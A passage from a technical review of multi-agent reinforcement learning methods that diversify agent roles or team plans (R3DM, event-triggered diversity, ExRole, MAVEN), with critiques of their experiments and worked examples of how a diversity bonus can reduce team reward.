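I(future; z | h_t) = E[Σ ln (p(a_l | h_l, z) / p(a_l | h_l)) + Σ ln (p(o_{l+1} | h_l, a_l, z) / p(o_{l+1} | h_l, a_l))]

where both sums run from l = t to t + k − 1. Goel and colleagues derive the role learning and this reward from a single lower bound, but the derivation uses approximations, so the bound isn't strict.

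The *policy reward* estimates the action sum. For one step, it is

KL(softmax(Q_i(h_i, z_i, ·)) ‖ (1/n)·Σ_j softmax(Q_i(h_i, z_j, ·)))

which compares how agent i would act in its own role with how it would act, on average, if it took each team member's role in turn. Suppose a team has two agents, and one would go left with probability 0.9 in its own role and 0.1 in its teammate's. The average is 0.5, and the agent earns 0.368 nats. If the two roles are the same, it earns nothing.

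The *dynamics reward* estimates the observation sum with a pair of predictors, as CDS does, but with the role in place of the identity:

β₁·ln q(o′ | h, a, z) − ln p(o′ | h, a)

R3DM sums both rewards over all agents, multiplies the policy part by a factor β₃, and adds the total to the team reward with a weight α of 0.05 or 0.1. Goel and colleagues set α, β₁ and β₃ separately for each map.

The rewards don't quite measure the mutual information in the formula. R3DM computes an agent's role from its history, so the role adds no information once the history is known, and the exact mutual information is zero. The policy reward is positive only because its calculation also includes how the agent would act in its teammates' roles. The dynamics reward doesn't substitute teammates' roles, so if both predictors are accurate, only the exploration term from CDS is left, (1 − β₁)·H(o′ | h, a). Because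 roles are computed from histories, the two drones will also have the same role until something else, such as a random action, makes their histories differ.

### How well R3DM works

Goel and colleagues compared R3DM with QMIX, ACORM, CIA, CDS and two other methods, with five runs on each of six SMAC maps and six SMACv2 scenarios. They report final win rates up to 20% higher than those of existing role-based methods on maps such as 3s5z_vs_3s6z, but don't say whether they mean percentage points. On that map, one R3DM agent lured three enemy Zealots away while its teammates split into two groups and fought the rest. ACORM's agents attacked together and lost.

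The gains were smaller in SMACv2. R3DM and ACORM won about equally often in two of the three five-against-five scenarios. In the three scenarios with ten agents against eleven enemies, every method learned poorly, and R3DM led slightly in two. Since β₁ was below 1 in five of the six SMACv2 scenarios, part of any advantage R3DM had there may come from exploration instead of roles.

CDS earned less reward than R3DM throughout SMACv2. Goel and colleagues think this is because CDS pushes every agent towards its own trajectory, which fragments the team. SMACv2 is also unusually hard for an identity bonus because its teams are random, so the same agent may control a different kind of unit in each battle.

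The ablations all used 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where β₁ was 1. R3DM without the contrastive loss did worse than the full method but still beat ACORM, which has the contrastive loss and no extra reward. This is good evidence that the reward helps on that map. With two to eight roles, the final results were statistically indistinguishable, though learning was fastest with three. Looking two steps ahead was no better than looking one, and looking five or ten ahead was worse, probably because prediction errors build up. Goel and colleagues therefore used one step, so the "future trajectory" in their experiments is just the next action and observation.

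### What a role bonus still rewards

With a role bonus, two agents can swap jobs without losing any reward, as long as their roles swap too. But R3DM still rewards a team for having more roles in use. Take four agents, and suppose each role chooses its own action with certainty, α is 0.1 and β₃ is 1. The policy part of the bonus, summed over the team, is then as follows:

| How the four agents divide up | Bonus per step |
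|---|---|
| Four different roles | 0.55 |
| Two pairs, each sharing a role | 0.28 |
| One role for everyone | 0 |

If the team does best when all four agents fire at the same enemy, this bonus works against the task, just as an identity bonus would. The contrastive loss limits the damage by pulling the roles in each cluster together, but the designer must choose the number of clusters in advance. On 5m_vs_6m, where five marines need to fight together, Goel and colleagues used the lower bonus weight and five clusters, enough for every marine to have its own role.

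R3DM's bonus grows with the size of the team because it sums the agents' rewards, whereas CDS averages them. If both methods gave each agent the same reward and used the same weight, R3DM's bonus would be ten times as large as CDS's in a team of ten.

### Changing behaviour when something happens

R3DM and ROMA recompute roles at every step. *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Büchi, Flageat and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents should instead change their behaviour when an event changes what the task requires. Such an event could be a door opening, a sensor detecting a target, or a teammate dropping out.

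In this method, all agents share one policy network. When an event occurs, a hypernetwork reads every agent's observation and gives each agent a small set of extra weights for the last layer of the policy. The agent keeps these weights until the next event. The hypernetwork can give several agents the same behaviour, or give one agent's old behaviour to another.

To measure diversity without reference to agents, Büchi and colleagues define *Neural Manifold Diversity*, or NMD:

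NMD = E[W₂(π(o), π′(o))]

Here π and π′ are two behaviours drawn at random from those in use, o is an observation, and W₂ is the Wasserstein distance between the action distributions. If the distributions are normal with the same spread, W₂ is the distance between their average actions.

SND uses the same distance but compares agents. Suppose agent 1 follows behaviour a for half an episode and then b, while agent 2 follows b and then a. If we average each agent's policy over the episode, the averages are equal, so SND is zero even though the agents always behaved differently. NMD equals the distance between a and b throughout. Büchi and colleagues acknowledge that SND would match NMD if we computed it separately at each moment. NMD's practical advantage is that it doesn't need a fixed list of agents, so it still works when an agent drops out or several agents share a behaviour.

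However, they estimate NMD from behaviours pooled across parallel copies of the game, so NMD can be positive even when all the agents in each copy behave alike, as long as behaviour differs between copies.

### What the theorem proves

The method has no diversity bonus. Like DiCo, it fixes the amount of diversity directly. Each behaviour's average action is a shared part plus c·u, where u is that behaviour's deviation and c is the target NMD divided by the current NMD of the deviations. Büchi and colleagues prove that the gradient of the return R then has the form

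∇_u R = c·P·∇_z R, with P = I − (u ⊗ ∇_u NMD) / NMD

where z is the policy's output. The matrix P is a projection that filters out changes to the overall amount of diversity, so training can alter how behaviours differ but not how much.

The proof treats NMD as proportional to the size of a single deviation, which is true only when all the deviations scale by the same factor. For example, if two deviations are 1 and 3, doubling both raises the distance between them from 2 to 4, but doubling only the first lowers it to 1. The projection result therefore holds for the whole set of deviations, not for each one separately.

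Büchi and colleagues conclude that diversity "does not interfere with reward maximization by design", which is more than the theorem supports. Suppose two agents each lose the square of their action, so that both should choose 0. If the target NMD is 1, the best they can do is choose 0.5 and −0.5, and the team loses 0.5. The target also mattered in their experiments, where teams did well with targets of roughly 0.2 to 1 in football and 0.5 to 1.8 in Dispersion, a task in which agents start together and must spread out to different goals.

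### What the event experiments found

Within those ranges, the method completed at least 95% of episodes on all four standard tasks, with five training runs per task. In football, with three agents against a scripted team, every other method finished near zero.

A new task called Pressure Plate tests whether agents can swap jobs. One of three agents must stand on a plate to hold a door open while the other two go through. One of those two must then stand on a second plate on the far side so that the first agent can follow. Only the event-based method solved the task. When the hypernetwork set behaviours only at the start of the episode, the last agent stayed stuck behind the door.

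The table gives the median percentage of episodes completed, with the standard deviation across five runs. In Navigation, agents use short-range sensors to search for goals. In Reverse Transport, they push a package from inside it.

| Variant | Navigation | Dispersion | Reverse Transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 96 ± 1 | 98 ± 1 | 100 ± 0 |
| Behaviours chosen only at the start | 88 ± 3 | 86 ± 5 | 100 ± 23 |
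| SND in place of NMD | 85 ± 15 | 90 ± 6 | 100 ± 30 |
| No control of diversity | 84 ± 9 | 91 ± 3 | 92 ± 37 |

Each component had a moderate effect on the median and a large effect on reliability. In Reverse Transport, the full method succeeded in all five runs, while the version without diversity control succeeded in three.

These ablations are more informative than the comparisons with other methods, because the event-based method gets extra help from hand-specified events and from a hypernetwork that needs every agent's observations even after training. Many real teams couldn't provide those observations. Büchi and colleagues also didn't test EOI, CDS or R3DM, so their results don't show how an event-based method compares with a mutual-information bonus.

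### Roles in teams of language models

Teams of language models can also learn to divide work when they share a reward. *Avalon-M1* (2026) uses collective rewards to train one model to assign copies of itself to different roles. On software tasks, training reduced the share of building roles by 25.8 percentage points and raised the shares of lead and verification roles by 11.5 and 13.5 points.

*ExRole* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) learns roles from records of earlier teamwork. Three agents take turns searching for evidence and answering questions that need several steps of reasoning. A network summarises what an agent has done so far and learns to predict the agent's next action, whether the agent will find useful evidence, and the team's final reward. K-means then groups the summaries into roles, which the program turns into written instructions such as "Researcher" or "Verifier". The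 reward covers the answers, the evidence and how the agents work, but includes no bonus for agents that differ from each other. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on two sets of questions.

| Roles | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from earlier teamwork | 31.5 | 49.0 |
| None | 20.0 | 38.0 |
| Written by hand | 13.0 | 31.5 |
| Learned, then shuffled | 8.5 | 42.3 |

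Hand-written roles did worse than no roles on both datasets, so merely telling agents to be different didn't help. Shuffled roles are harder to explain, since they did worst on MuSiQue but better than no roles on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

The researchers also changed the agents' roles and the order in which they spoke. Knowing an agent's role still reduced the error in predicting its next action by about 19%, after they accounted for its identity and turn. An agent that took over a role therefore also took on the behaviour associated with it.

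A second version of ExRole gives roles partly separate trainable weights and adds a loss term that encourages diversity between roles. It had no clear advantage over the simpler version, scoring 30.0 on MuSiQue and 50.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

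## Diversifying the team's joint plans instead of its members

A role bonus lets agents swap jobs, but like an identity bonus it still favours teams whose members behave differently. MAVEN, short for multi-agent variational exploration, instead varies what the whole team does from one episode to the next. Every agent receives the same random variable z, which stays fixed for the whole episode. An extra training term raises the mutual information between z and the team's joint trajectory. Identical agents can achieve high mutual information, for example by all going left when z is 1 and all going right when z is 2.

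Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) proposed the method in *MAVEN* to fix a weakness of QMIX, whose agents can settle early on a poor joint action and never find a better one.

### How QMIX settles on the wrong joint action

Because QMIX's team value never falls when one agent's own value rises, each agent can rank its actions without knowing what its teammates will do. For the same reason, QMIX can't represent a game in which an agent's right ranking depends on what its teammates do. Mahajan and colleagues give an example in which two agents each choose A, B or C once. Agent 1 picks the row and agent 2 picks the column.

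| Team reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.4 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If agent 2 picks A, then A is agent 1's best action. If agent 2 picks B, then A is agent 1's worst. After training on all nine joint actions equally often, QMIX had these values:

| QMIX's estimate | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.08 | 6.08 | 8.95 |
| B | 6.00 | 5.99 | 8.87 |
| C | 8.99 | 8.99 | 11.87 |

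The highest estimate is for both agents picking C, so the team earns 10 instead of the possible 10.4. With a teammate that picks at random, C always earns 10, while A earns only 6.8 on average because of the zero.

The loss here is small, but Mahajan and colleagues proved that it can be much larger. Their theorem covers n agents with k actions each, where k is at least 3. The best joint action pays R + δ, b near misses pay 0, and the other a joint actions pay R. (In general, b is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n + s − 1, s) for s from 1 to k − 2, and a is kⁿ − b − 1.) If training visits every joint action equally often, QMIX settles for R whenever

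0 < δ ≤ R·(√(a(b + 1)/(a + b)) − 1)

In the example, R is 10, a is 6 and b is 2, so the limit on δ is 5. QMIX would end up with a reward of 10 even if two As gave 15.

When every joint action is visited equally often, training amounts to finding the monotonic table closest to the true one in squared error. The proof compares two candidates. One assigns 10 to the six joint actions whose reward is 10 and 3.47 to the other three, for a total error of 72.1. The other assigns 10.4 to the best joint action and 7.5 to the rest, for a total error of 150. Training therefore favours the first table, which steers the agents away from A. The errors would be equal if the reward for both agents choosing A were 15.

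Another theorem covers agents that usually take the highest-valued action but sometimes explore. Mahajan and colleagues conclude from it that more exploration makes QMIX less likely to learn the best action. But the formula in their proof leaves out a division by a + b. When exploration makes all nine joint actions equally common, the formula puts the limit on δ at 3.24R, whereas the earlier theorem gives 0.5R. With the division restored, no positive δ meets the theorem's condition. The theorem therefore doesn't establish the conclusion, though it may still be true in some games, since random exploration is what makes A look bad.

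How good A looks to an agent depends heavily on its teammate's choices. If agent 2 divides its other choices evenly between B and C, A is agent 1's best action only when agent 2 picks A more than about 93% of the time. Agents that explore independently will rarely pick A that often.

Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *UneVEn*, analyse the same trap, which researchers call *relative overgeneralisation*, in a hunting game. Two agents earn r if they catch the prey together and lose p if only one of them tries. Leaving future rewards aside, trying to catch the prey looks worse than moving away when

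r < p·(1/π − 2)

where π is the probability that the teammate tries. If agents choose at random among three actions, π is 1/3, and they fall into the trap when p exceeds r. If π is above 1/2, no penalty is large enough to mislead them.

MAVEN is meant to escape the trap by committing all the agents to one plan for a whole episode. If some value of z makes both agents favour A, they learn the reward for choosing it together.

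### One plan per episode

MAVEN extends QMIX with a variable z, which a small network computes from a random number and the initial state before the first step of each episode. In the experiments, z had 16 possible values. A hypernetwork turns z into weights for the last layer of the agents' value network, so each value of z gives the agents a different set of action values. QMIX's mixing network combines these as usual, and the agents take their highest-valued actions, with occasional random ones.

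For each z, the team value still has QMIX's restriction. MAVEN relies on at least one of the 16 restricted approximations ranking the best joint action highest. The agents share one network, which also receives each agent's identity. This lets them behave differently under the same z, but the objective doesn't require them to.

The value networks learn from the ordinary QMIX loss, L, using each episode's z. The network that chooses z is a separate policy. It learns by policy gradient from the team's total reward for the episode, J, so it gradually chooses plans that bring higher reward more often.

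With only these two objectives, all 16 values of z could lead to the same behaviour. MAVEN therefore adds a lower bound, V, on the mutual information between z and the joint trajectory τ:

I(z; τ) ≥ V = H(z) + E[ln q(z | τ)]

DIAYN and the identity methods start from the same bound, but here z replaces the skill or the agent's identity, and the whole team's behaviour replaces one agent's. The predictor q is a recurrent network that takes the episode as input and predicts z. With 16 possible values of z, the mutual information can't exceed ln 16, or 2.77 nats.

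To make V differentiable, MAVEN replaces the chosen actions in τ with softmax probabilities computed from each agent's action values. The gradient of V can then adjust the value networks directly. Unlike DIAYN and CDS, MAVEN adds no bonus to the agents' reward.

The full objective, which training maximises, is

J + λ_MI·V − λ_QL·L

Mahajan and colleagues set λ_QL to 1 throughout. They set λ_MI, which weights the bonus, to 1 in their matrix game and 0.001 in StarCraft.

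The policy over z is trained on J and a small entropy bonus, but not on V, so it can stop choosing a plan that is easy to recognise but earns little. An identity bonus has no such safeguard, because a team can't stop using one of its agents. The safeguard is only partial, since V also changes the action values for the plans that remain in use.

After training, the agents act separately but still need the same z. *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022) points out that MAVEN chooses z from the initial state, on the assumption that this state is known at test time. If no agent can see the full initial state, the team needs another way to agree on z, such as a message at the start or a value fixed in advance.

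### Results in the original experiments

Mahajan and colleagues first extended the matrix game to ten steps. The two agents' first joint decision sends them down one of two branches, and QMIX can't represent the rewards for that decision. The agents can earn a total of 13 on one branch and at most 10 on the other. To earn 13, they must repeat one joint action and then switch to a different one at the end. A reward of zero ends the game. Across 20 training runs of 100,000 steps, QMIX's median return was 10 and MAVEN's was 13.

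Gupta and colleagues, including two of MAVEN's four authors, later repeated this game with only 35,000 training steps. In their runs, MAVEN and the other existing methods often chose the wrong branch early and rarely reached the best return. MAVEN apparently needs the longer training to escape the wrong branch.

In StarCraft, Mahajan and colleagues trained MAVEN, QMIX and three other methods for 10 million steps. MAVEN's median win rate was substantially higher than the others' on two super hard maps, corridor and 6h_vs_8z, and similar to QMIX's on easier maps. The Hydralisks on 6h_vs_8z need to concentrate their fire on the same enemies, so a varied set of team plans can help even in finding behaviour where the members act alike.

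Units in these battles start fighting almost at once, which leaves little room to test exploration. The researchers therefore built two maps. In one, two Marines can reach an enemy Zealot through a short corridor or a long one, and the short corridor closes after 5 million steps. QMIX never recovered, while MAVEN quickly switched to the long corridor. Mahajan and colleagues explain that MAVEN had tied the long corridor to a value of z, so the team could return to that plan when it became useful.

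This shows well why a team benefits from having several plans, but the comparison put QMIX at a disadvantage. QMIX's share of random actions had fallen to 5% within the first 50,000 steps, long before the corridor closed. MAVEN had the same 5% rate, but it could also try a different z. Raising QMIX's exploration rate after the closure would have been a simpler remedy to compare with MAVEN.

The other map is a branching cave with a Zealot at every point except the dead ends. Two Marines earn the extra reward only if they turn right at every junction but the last. MAVEN earned more reward than any of the other methods in caves of depth 3 and 4.

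### What the mutual-information term contributed

To test what each part of MAVEN contributes, Mahajan and colleagues retrained it on a small corridor map with parts changed or removed. Choosing z uniformly at random instead of with a learned policy lowered performance, and also removing the mutual-information term lowered it further. Without that term, a learned policy over z still did better than a uniform one.

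The term therefore helped when the program chose plans evenly, and learning to choose among them helped too. This fits the explanation that the team must first have distinct plans and then concentrate on the good ones. However, the evidence comes from one map, and the researchers didn't measure how different the plans were.

They also tried a predictor that infers z at every step instead of once per trajectory. In theory, this spreads the differences between plans over the whole episode, while the trajectory version allows plans to differ in only a few decisions. In most scenarios the two performed about equally well.

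Using more values of z was only loosely associated with better results, and the effect was inconclusive on the small corridor map. Each added plan gives the team another chance to find a good one but leaves less training for each.

### How MAVEN fared in other researchers' tests

*QVMix and QVMix-Max* (Leroy, Ernst and colleagues, 2020) compared MAVEN with QMIX on eight StarCraft maps, with ten training runs each. On seven of the maps, both methods won at least 96% of battles, leaving little room for improvement. On the eighth, 3s5z, QMIX won 40% and MAVEN 40.8%, so varying the team's plan didn't fix whatever was holding QMIX back. The paper's own method, QVMix, won 86.6% on that map by learning an additional function that estimates the value of each state.

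A wider comparison comes from Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Conditionally Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, COE, also coordinates exploration, but it counts how often the team has tried each combination of actions. During training, the agents choose their actions in a fixed order. Agent i picks the action with the highest value of

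Q_i + c·√(2·ln N(s, earlier actions) / N(s, earlier actions, a_i))

where N counts past visits and the "earlier actions" are those that the agents before it have just chosen. The bonus is large for an action that the team has rarely tried in combination with those choices. After training, the agents drop the bonus and act independently.

Zhao and colleagues built COE and MAVEN on the same QMIX network and ran each method five times on nine tasks, for 4 million steps. The table shows average returns, except in the StarCraft rows, which show the fraction of battles won. The averages cover all of training, so both faster learning and a better final result raise them.

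| Task | QMIX | MAVEN | COE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 18.20 | 19.57 | 17.77 |
| Sparse Tag | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Sparse Spread | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Foraging, 10×10, 3 agents, 3 items | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Foraging, 15×15, 3 agents, 5 items | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Foraging, 15×15, 4 agents, 3 items | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| Foraging, 15×15, 4 agents, 5 items | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
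| StarCraft, 2s_vs_1sc | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| StarCraft, 3s_vs_5z | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

MAVEN did worse than QMIX on all six tasks with sparse rewards, where better exploration should matter most. Slow learning doesn't fully explain this. In the foraging task with four agents and three items, MAVEN's highest average score at any point in training was 0.06, against 0.51 for QMIX. But MAVEN had the best result on Adversary and won more often than QMIX on 3s_vs_5z.

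One plausible reason is that the policy over z has nothing to learn from until some plan earns a reward. Before that, the mutual-information term can make the plans distinct without making them useful. In a foraging task, the team could follow 16 recognisable routes around the grid without collecting anything.

The way Zhao and colleagues tuned MAVEN also makes its low scores harder to interpret. They chose its settings using one task from each benchmark, but MAVEN barely learned on two of those three tasks, which made them a poor basis for choosing. The selected settings gave the agents mutual information as an intrinsic reward, in place of the original recurrent trajectory predictor. The final comparison also lacks a version of MAVEN without the mutual-information term, so we can't tell whether that term or the rest of the method caused the poor results.

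Gupta and colleagues tested MAVEN on the problem it was meant to solve. In their larger hunting game, eight agents chase three prey, and at least three agents must work together to make a capture. A capture earns a reward of 1, and an attempt by only one or two agents is penalized. MAVEN and the simpler VDN both learned the task when the penalty was 0 or 0.004, and both failed when it was 0.008 or higher.

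Gupta and colleagues attribute this to MAVEN exploring varied joint behaviour without targeting the joint actions that would reveal the reward. Their method trains the agents simultaneously on similar tasks with different rewards. Some of these tasks have weaker penalties and are easier to learn. Agents that have learned to capture together in an easier task then try it more often in the real one. The method solved the game at every penalty they tested, up to 0.016.

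Amato calls MAVEN very influential but complex, and notes that more recent methods can outperform it. One of these is MASER, which rewards agents for moving towards promising situations from past experience. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) cites results in which MASER outperforms MAVEN on tasks with sparse rewards, and reports a method that beats MASER. But Papadopoulos and colleagues found that MASER did poorly on most of the cooperative tasks in their benchmark, so beating MAVEN on one set of tasks is weak evidence that a method will do well on others.

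### Whether the StarCraft advantage survived

MAVEN's best-known results are its wins over QMIX on the corridor and 6h_vs_8z maps. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Harding and colleagues, 2021) showed that QMIX can do very well on both maps without a shared plan variable, with changes only to its settings and training details.

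| QMIX version | corridor | 6h_vs_8z |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0% | 0% |
| General tuned settings | 100% | 84% |
| Settings tuned for each map | 100% | 93% |

These are median win rates after training on 10 million steps of experience. Hu and colleagues chose the general settings on two other maps, but for 6h_vs_8z they reduced the rate of random actions more slowly. The 84% on 6h_vs_8z therefore depends partly on tuning to that map, unlike the 100% on corridor.

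Some of the changes were simple. On corridor, Hu and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to using Adam instead of RMSProp as the optimiser. On 6h_vs_8z, the win rate rose by 38% when they reduced random actions over 500,000 steps instead of 100,000, but training collapsed when they did so over a million. Mahajan and colleagues had used RMSProp and reduced random actions over only 50,000 steps, so some of MAVEN's advantage may have come from compensating for a baseline that stopped exploring too soon.

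Hu and colleagues didn't run MAVEN, and they used a newer version of StarCraft II, whose results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Their study therefore can't show that tuned QMIX beats tuned MAVEN. But MAVEN's results on these two maps are no longer a reason to choose it. On corridor, tuned QMIX already wins every battle, so adding a shared plan can't raise its win rate.

The study also casts doubt on the idea that QMIX's restriction was the problem in StarCraft. Hu and colleagues tuned several methods similarly and compared them on hard and super hard maps. QMIX averaged 94.9%, ahead of QPLEX (92.5%) and weighted QMIX (90.5%), which both relax its restriction. Gupta and colleagues likewise argue that StarCraft's standard reward doesn't create the trap, because it doesn't penalize losing units. When they added a penalty that made the team's own units count as much as the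 enemy's, QMIX failed on many maps.

The restriction still applies in games like the 3×3 example, whichever optimiser is used, but a designer can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the reward. Hu and colleagues used a similar game that gives a reward of 12 if both agents pick the first action and −12 if only one does. QMIX learned the wrong joint action, but it learned the right one after they changed the −12 to −0.5. This works only if the designer knows that the penalty is there to guide learning and doesn't represent real harm, such as a damaged robot.

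### What MAVEN can show about differences between agents

MAVEN rewards differences between episodes, so its results are weak evidence about differences between agents. Suppose two agents can each enter one of two rooms, and a fair coin sets z before each episode. The table gives the mutual information, in nats, for three ways of using the rooms.

| Behaviour | z and the pair of rooms | Identity and room | Identity and room, given z |
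|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents enter the room that z names | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| z decides which agent enters which room | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Each agent always enters its own room | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

MAVEN's objective gives the first two teams the same score, although one never divides the work and the other always does. It gives the third team a score of zero, although that team also always divides the work. So MAVEN may beat QMIX without making the members more different from one another, and when it loses, as in Zhao and colleagues' foraging tasks, the loss isn't evidence that making members different harmed the team.

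To find out whether a MAVEN team divides its work, a researcher can measure the quantity in the last column by training a classifier to guess an agent's identity from its behaviour and z together. In principle, the same quantity could serve as a diversity bonus. It would reward agents for splitting up within an episode without penalising them for swapping places between episodes, as a plain identity bonus does. None of these studies tested this bonus.

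MAVEN's experiments are more informative about the value of keeping several plans. The blocked-corridor experiment shows that a team can benefit from a plan it isn't currently using, and the ablations suggest that a mutual-information term helps keep plans distinct. CDS's lead over MAVEN in football is harder to interpret because the two methods differ in architecture and backbone as well as in what they diversify.

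*GHQ* (2023) lists MAVEN, ROMA and CDS together as methods that raise a bound on mutual information. The methods differ in which variables they connect and in where the resulting bonus goes:

| Objective | Mutual information between | What varies | Who is paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, in EOI | An agent's identity and its observation | Behaviour from agent to agent | Each agent, for its own observations |
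| Identity, in CDS | An agent's identity and its trajectory | Behaviour from agent to agent | The whole team, through an average over agents |
| Role, in R3DM | An agent's role and its next steps | Behaviour from role to role | The whole team, through a sum over agents |
| Shared plan, in MAVEN | z and the joint trajectory | The team's behaviour from episode to episode | No agent; a loss term adjusts the shared networks |

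## Why a diversity bonus can lower team reward

Some tasks require agents to do the same thing in the same place. In these tasks, a bonus for behavior that reveals which agent is acting rewards them for acting differently from one another. A small example shows how large the bonus must be to outweigh the task reward.

A team of n agents acts in an environment with at least n rooms. An episode lasts k steps, and the team earns a single reward R if all the agents stand in the same room throughout. Each agent also receives EOI's bonus, α·p(i | o), where its observation o contains only the room it is in.

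If the agents all stand together, the classifier can only guess, so each agent earns α/n per step. If each agent has a room of its own, the classifier is always right and each earns α per step. Standing together therefore costs each agent α·k·(1 − 1/n) in lost bonus and brings in R. Separation pays better once

α > R / (k·(1 − 1/n))

For two agents, 30 steps and R = 1, this crossover comes at a weight of 1/15, or about 0.067. At a weight of 0.07, each agent gets 2.05 for standing together and 2.10 for standing apart, so the agents give up the whole team reward for an extra 0.05 each.

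The crossover falls as the task gets longer. If the agents had to stand together for 300 steps, a weight of 0.0067 would be enough to separate them. Team size matters less, because the crossover for a very large team is still half the crossover for two agents.

### A frequent bonus and a late reward

The formula assumes that the agents have already learned about R. Until they have earned R at least once, their value estimates reflect only the bonus, so any positive weight on it can drive them apart. They receive the bonus from the first step of the first episode, but two agents that each picked one of two rooms at random at every step would stay together for all 30 steps in only about one episode in a billion.

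Discounting further favors the diversity bonus over the team reward. With a discount factor of 0.98, which Jiang and Lu used in their grid worlds, a reward of 1 on the thirtieth step is worth 0.557 at the start, while a bonus received on each of the thirty steps is worth 22.7 times a single bonus. This lowers the crossover weight for two agents from 0.067 to 0.049. If standing together earns the reward only half the time, the crossover weight halves.

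In Jiang and Lu's experiments with MAAC, a fully recognisable agent earns α·T·(1 − 1/n) more bonus over an episode, before discounting, than an agent recognised only at chance level. Here α is the bonus weight, T is the number of steps and n is the number of agents. The difference is 1.5 in Windy Maze, where the second dot is worth 1, and 3.6 at the starting weight in ten-a-side football, where a goal is worth 1.

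The bonus still helped in Windy Maze because the agents earned it by going to different dots. A bonus that outweighs the task reward does harm only when the two favour different behaviour. The maze results at high α suggest that this can happen even in a task where agents can divide the work.

### Distinguishable behaviour can be useless

Mutual information measures how well behaviour identifies an agent, whether or not the behaviour helps the team. Once behaviour reliably identifies each of the n agents, the mutual information is at its maximum of ln n, and the bonus doesn't increase if the agents differ in a more useful way.

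Agents can earn the full diversity bonus with very small differences in behaviour. In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) point out that rescaling a variable doesn't change its mutual information with another variable. Two robots that always stop a centimetre apart can therefore score as highly as two that always stop ten metres apart, if the classifier can tell the positions apart. Many behaviours reach the maximum score, and training tends to find the easiest. Park and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with DIAYN, the method that had taught another simulated robot to run. The four-legged robot learned to hold different poses without going anywhere.

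Other work on single agents describes the same problem. *CIC* (2022) gives the example of an agent with four skills in a grid of 100 cells. The agent can reach maximum mutual information by assigning each skill to a neighbouring cell, which leaves 96 cells unexplored. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024) attributes such results to how easily neural networks detect small numerical differences. In *Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (2020), a robot trained with a mutual-information objective seemed to make the same clockwise turn whichever skill it used. The paper suggests that a detail such as the height of one limb at a certain moment can reveal the skill to the predictor.

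This weakness can keep the bonus from lowering team reward. Suppose each agent in the worked example has an arm whose position is part of its observations, and agent 1 keeps its arm up while agent 2 keeps its arm down. The classifier can then identify them in any room, so they receive the full bonus whether they stand together or apart. Standing together therefore yields R more than standing apart at every bonus weight, and the crossover disappears.

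When agents earn the bonus by twitching, it no longer separates agents that should meet, but it also wouldn't separate four maze agents competing for the same dots. A twitch is harmless only if agents can do it while working. An agent that has to stop working to twitch will do so whenever the extra bonus exceeds the team reward it loses.

The number of harmless signatures available to agents depends on the classifier's input. If the input includes a robot's joint angles, the robot can make itself recognisable in many ways while staying in place. In a grid world where an agent observes only the cells around it, moving elsewhere may be the only way to be recognisable, so the bonus is more likely to affect the task. The experiments with poses and turns used single agents, so they don't show how often teams learn harmless signatures.

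The ceiling of ln n also doesn't limit the total bonus. In the worked example, the agents fully reveal their identities on the first step, but EOI gives them the bonus again on each of the other 29 steps.

### Private payments in a shared task

When agents share one reward, an agent that lowers the team's reward lowers its own by the same amount. The best joint behaviour for the team is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its own behaviour while the others keep theirs. EOI also gives each agent a private bonus, so an agent can gain from a change that lowers the team's reward, and the team's best joint behaviour may no longer be an equilibrium.

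Suppose there are four agents but only two rooms, with k = 30, R = 1 and α = 0.05. The table shows what each agent earns per episode once the classifier has adjusted.

| Where the agents stand | Team reward | Each agent's training reward |
|---|---|---|
| All four in one room | 1 | 1.375 |
| Three in one room, one in the other | 0 | 0.5 for the three, 1.5 for the one |
| Two in each room | 0 | 0.75 |

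Starting from the first row, any agent can raise its own training reward from 1.375 to 1.5 by leaving. One of the remaining three can then raise its own from 0.5 to 0.75 by joining it. After that, no agent gains by moving. All four agents end up with less training reward than they started with, and the team has lost its reward.

If the agents instead received the average of the four bonuses, each would get 1.375 for standing together and 0.75 for any split, so no agent would have a reason to leave. The harm in this case comes entirely from giving each agent its own bonus.

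Sharing the bonus brings back the credit-assignment problem that separate bonuses avoid, and it doesn't fully protect team reward. When there is a room for every agent, full separation gives each one the whole α per step, so averaging the bonuses doesn't change the crossover. Summing them, as R3DM does with its role bonus, makes the crossover much lower. If ten agents had to stand together for 30 steps, the crossover would be 0.037 with EOI's bonuses averaged and 0.0037 with them summed.

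Private rewards can also be tied more closely to the task. *Constructive Conflict-Driven Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Diversity* (2025) makes cooperating agents compete in order to improve the team's performance. A central critic estimates the value of the agents' current actions, and a separate module gives the agents ranked rewards. EOI's classifier, by contrast, has no information about the value of an action, so an agent can score well on it without helping the team.

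### A classifier that rewards old habits

EOI's feedback loop turns small differences between agents into a division of labour, but it also strengthens chance habits that don't suit the task, and these can be hard to reverse. Suppose the two agents in the worked example have settled in separate rooms, with a bonus weight of 0.05. Each receives 1.5 per episode. If agent 1 spends an episode in agent 2's room, the team receives R, but the classifier mistakes agent 1 for agent 2, so agent 1's bonus is almost zero. Its total is about 1 instead of 1.5, which discourages it from visiting again.

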